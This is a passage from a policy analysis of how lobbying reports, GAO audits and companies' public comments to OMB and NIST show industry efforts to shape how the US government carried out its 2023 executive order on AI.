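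The result would need to be compared with the number of all clients that mentioned AI in the same quarter, counted by the same rules, to show what share of them named the order. Separating an entry's first appearance from later repeats would also help, since registrants such as the Chamber reuse their text.

The same data would allow a better test of the White House figures. A researcher could take the pages from the fourth quarter of 2023 that name the order and also list the Executive Office of the President, and count the client-lobbyist pairs on them. If there were 100 pairs, at most 100 lobbyists for clients that named the order on those pages could have raised it with the White House. The count would miss lobbyists whose clients used only a general entry on AI.

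## What the reports leave out and what other records add

Filers describe their own lobbying, so whether a mention of the order is reliable depends on how carefully they complete the form. Even careful filers do not have to disclose what they asked for. A yearly federal audit gives some idea of the reports' accuracy, and the comments that companies sent to agencies show their positions much more clearly than the reports do.

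### What the auditors checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews a sample of lobbying reports every year. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) covers the third quarter of 2023 through the second quarter of 2024, including the first three quarters in which the order was in force. GAO drew a random sample of 100 quarterly reports from the 67,577 that showed at least $5,000 in income or expenses. It surveyed and interviewed the filers and asked them for supporting documents.

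GAO estimated that filers could document income or expenses for 93 percent of reports. In about 4 percent, the reported amount differed from the documented amount by more than $10,000. The law doesn't require filers to keep these records, so not having them isn't in itself a violation.

Lobbyists disclosed their past government jobs less reliably. GAO estimated that 21 percent of reports included lobbyists who had not properly disclosed a covered post. It suggested that some may not realise that certain posts, such as paid congressional internships, count. These omissions make it harder to use the reports to trace former officials who lobbied on AI, but they have little effect on what the reports show about which clients lobbied on the order.

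The audit is much less useful for checking line 16, the description of specific issues, where the order would appear. GAO asked for documents on the money, the lobbyists, the bodies contacted and the issue codes, but not on that description. The 93 percent figure therefore can't show whether the Chamber's entry on the order is accurate, or whether Oracle was right to leave the order out of its reports. GAO also had no mandate to find organisations that failed to register, or to determine whether the reports covered all the lobbying that took place.

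The results are less reassuring for line 17, which lists the government bodies contacted. Filers amended 23 of the 100 reports after hearing from GAO, and the most common reason, recorded 19 times, was a change to that list. Public Citizen used line 17 to count White House lobbying.

Some filers also seem to have listed agencies they hadn't lobbied that quarter. GAO originally found that 36 of the 100 reports disclosed lobbying of federal agencies. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) lowered the number to 31, because the auditors had counted every agency on the form instead of only those that the filers confirmed as relevant to the quarter. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for caution about lists that never change, such as Microsoft's list of 27 bodies.

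The 2026 audit covers the third quarter of 2024 through the second quarter of 2025, so the two audits together cover the whole time the order was in force. The main results barely changed. In the 2026 audit, 94 percent of reports had documented income or expenses, and about 22 percent may have omitted a past government post. Filers amended only nine of the 101 sampled reports this time.

### How the law is enforced

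When a registrant breaks the reporting rules, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House notify it in writing. If it doesn't respond adequately within 60 days, they refer the case to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. That office can seek a civil penalty of up to $200,000 for each violation, and a criminal conviction can bring up to five years in prison.

Such penalties are rare. GAO counted 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports from 2015 to 2024, of which about 63 percent were still pending in December 2024. The Justice Department took one civil action in 2024, which ended with a $65,000 penalty and the lobbyist agreeing to retire permanently from federal lobbying. It reported no criminal action that year, and GAO found no civil or criminal action in 2025. By early 2026 the office had one full-time employee doing this work, with help from part-time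 paralegals and, as needed, lawyers.

All the referrals in these figures concern reports that registrants never filed. A registrant that files on time but writes "issues related to artificial intelligence" where it should have named the order probably runs very little risk. A vague entry is therefore weak evidence that a company did not lobby on the order.

### Comments on the budget office's memorandum

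Within days of the signing, OMB (2023) invited comments, due by 5 December 2023, on its draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI, including the minimum safeguards that the order called for. This was the first major opportunity to comment on an action implementing the order.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) responded by letter on the last day. Its lobbying report for the same quarter names both the order and this draft but gives no position on either. In the letter, the Chamber welcomed government use of AI and strongly supported the draft's emphasis on collaboration between agencies and with business. Most of its requests would have reduced the conditions on agencies' use of AI. For example, it wanted public inventories of agencies' AI systems to cover only high-risk uses.

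OMB replied to the comments as a group in OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), published with the final memorandum on 28 March 2024. It had received 208 submissions. Several of the Chamber's requests can be set beside what OMB did:

| The Chamber's request | OMB's decision |
|---|---|
| More time to comment | Refused |
| A definition of "rights-impacting" that doesn't catch low-risk uses | Adjusted the definitions, added some uses to the lists and removed others |
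| A check that "negative feedback" about an AI system has merit | Clarified that negative feedback alone doesn't oblige an agency to stop using a system |
| Waivers from the safeguards to protect sensitive information | Required agencies to recertify waivers each year and publish a summary of each |
| International definitions where possible, such as the OECD's | Kept the definition of AI from a 2020 statute |

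The clarification on negative feedback is the closest match, but the Chamber may not have prompted it. OMB attributed this group of changes to "several comments" without naming the commenters. Its staff may also have noticed the problem themselves, since the draft could be read as giving any group of critics a veto.

OMB departed from the Chamber's position on waivers. Other commenters had complained that agencies' chief AI officers would have too much discretion to exempt systems, and OMB added reporting duties that addressed that complaint.

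OMB's largest concession on timing was to move the deadline for agencies to put the safeguards in place from 1 August to 1 December 2024. Many commenters had thought agencies could not meet the earlier date, but the Chamber's letter did not raise this issue. It complained that agencies' impact assessments and tests had no timelines, which it feared would hold up purchases. The Chamber had also joined nine other industry groups, including TechNet and BSA | The Software Alliance, in asking for a longer comment period. Reporting only that business groups wanted "more time" and that OMB "extended the deadline" would wrongly suggest that the extension answered these requests.

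Other parts of the draft clearly affected companies that sell AI to the government. Some commenters warned that documenting all of a model's training data would be infeasible and could expose trade secrets. OMB answered that its wording, "sufficient descriptive information", already allowed for summaries. It kept the requirements for vendors' data because flawed training data affects how a system performs. Commenters also asked for common forms that a vendor could complete once and use with every agency, and OMB agreed to coordinate shared templates and examples. It rejected a proposal to run the AI safeguards through FedRAMP, the government's central security approval program for cloud services.

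The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) drew on comments by several rights groups and called for a way to add to the lists of covered uses. OMB declined to write an updating procedure into the memorandum but moved the lists to an appendix, where it could change them more easily. It also added several kinds of biometric identification to the uses presumed to affect people's rights. Commenters had proposed banning uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, but OMB would not ban any use outright.

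### Comments to NIST

NIST's request for information drew comments from a wider range of AI companies. NIST (2023) published it on 21 December 2023 and asked for help with its tasks under the order, including guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, evaluating models and red-team testing. Comments were due by 2 February 2024.

NIST lists more than 240 comments. Amazon, Anthropic, the Chamber, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all filed on the last day, and IBM filed the day before. The comments show that each of these organizations tried to shape how the government carried out the order, which is unclear from the lobbying reports for most of them. This doesn't mean their lobbyists should have listed the order on line 16, because a company can send NIST a comment without making a lobbying contact. Oracle isn't on NIST's list, which is consistent with its lobbying reports,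 though a trade association may have commented on its behalf.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted flexible guidance that built on NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It opposed a "one-size-fits-all" approach and pointed out that small businesses lack the staff and money of large ones. On red-team testing, it asked for guidance specific to each industry, and suggested that NIST explain how far a business that buys an AI system can rely on the vendor's own tests. The Chamber also wrote of "serious process concerns triggered by the Executive Order", mainly because NIST had refused a 60-day extension. (The letter misnumbers the order as 14410.)

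Microsoft supported NIST's work under the order but thought guidance could be more specific on red-team testing and on provenance, or how to establish where content came from. It also wanted progress on evaluation and measurement. Its lobbying report for the third quarter of 2024 gives none of this detail.

The most technical of these comments is OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). OpenAI argued that evaluators should measure how much an AI system adds to a risk beyond what people can already do without it. It also described its test of whether GPT-4 helps people find information about creating biological threats. The participants were biology experts and students. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet and other non-AI sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" from the model, too small to be conclusive.

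OpenAI recommended, based on this experience, that evaluators work closely with AI experts to bring out everything a model can do, and with specialists in the relevant risk area, such as biosecurity. It also recommended that standards account for the high cost of tests on human subjects. OpenAI warned NIST that labels for AI-generated content have limits, because cropping or resizing an image can destroy a watermark and anyone can easily remove metadata that records the image's origin.

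In April 2024, NIST issued several drafts for comment, including a profile on generative AI to accompany the Risk Management Framework, a report on synthetic content and a plan for international work on AI standards (NIST 2024). NIST had already announced in its December request that it was developing a companion to the framework, as the order required, when the Chamber wrote in support of one. The draft profile is therefore not evidence that the Chamber influenced that decision.

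Two later calls for comment concerned AI developers more directly. In February 2024, the Commerce Department asked for views on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In September 2024, it proposed a rule that would have made the order's reporting duty for large models permanent. A developer's comments on that proposal are a better guide to its view of section 4.2 than its comments to OMB about agencies' own use of AI.

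### Influence or expertise

All these comments came after the signing, so they aren't evidence of who influenced the order. AI companies did deal with the White House before then. The voluntary commitments they made in July 2023 share a phrase with the order's title and establish both contact and some continuity of policy. But it's unclear from the commitments whether a company proposed any provision of the order, or whether officials had already settled on their aims and used the talks to get companies to agree.

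People have reason to distrust such contact. The companies the order would affect most had the most to gain from shaping it, and they could afford lobbyists to follow up any meeting. Their advice could be technically sound and still serve their interests. For example, OpenAI's proposed baseline measures only what a model adds to what is already on the internet. If the internet already gives an attacker most of what they need, this will make the model look less dangerous than measuring everything it can provide. Asking evaluators to work closely with AI experts also favours the companies that employ most of those experts.

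The reasons for consulting the companies are equally concrete. OpenAI had run a controlled study on a danger that the order specifically mentions, so NIST officials writing guidelines on such tests had good reason to ask what had been difficult or expensive about it. Using a control group is also ordinary scientific practice, whatever OpenAI stood to gain from it. OpenAI also conceded in its comment that red-team testing alone can't quantify a risk and that people could easily remove the metadata it was adding to its own images, both of which were awkward admissions for the company.

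The two accounts are compatible, since a company can give officials information they need while choosing what to supply with its own interests in mind. It therefore matters whether anyone else can check the advice. NIST published OpenAI's comment alongside those from the Center for AI Safety, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and National Nurses United. OMB explained why it accepted some requests and refused others, and its changes moved partly towards what vendors wanted and partly towards what rights groups wanted, which is evidence against simple capture by industry. A private call to a White House aide in the summer of 2023 left no comparable record, and at most would have added the Executive Office of the President to the list on line 17 of a lobbying report.
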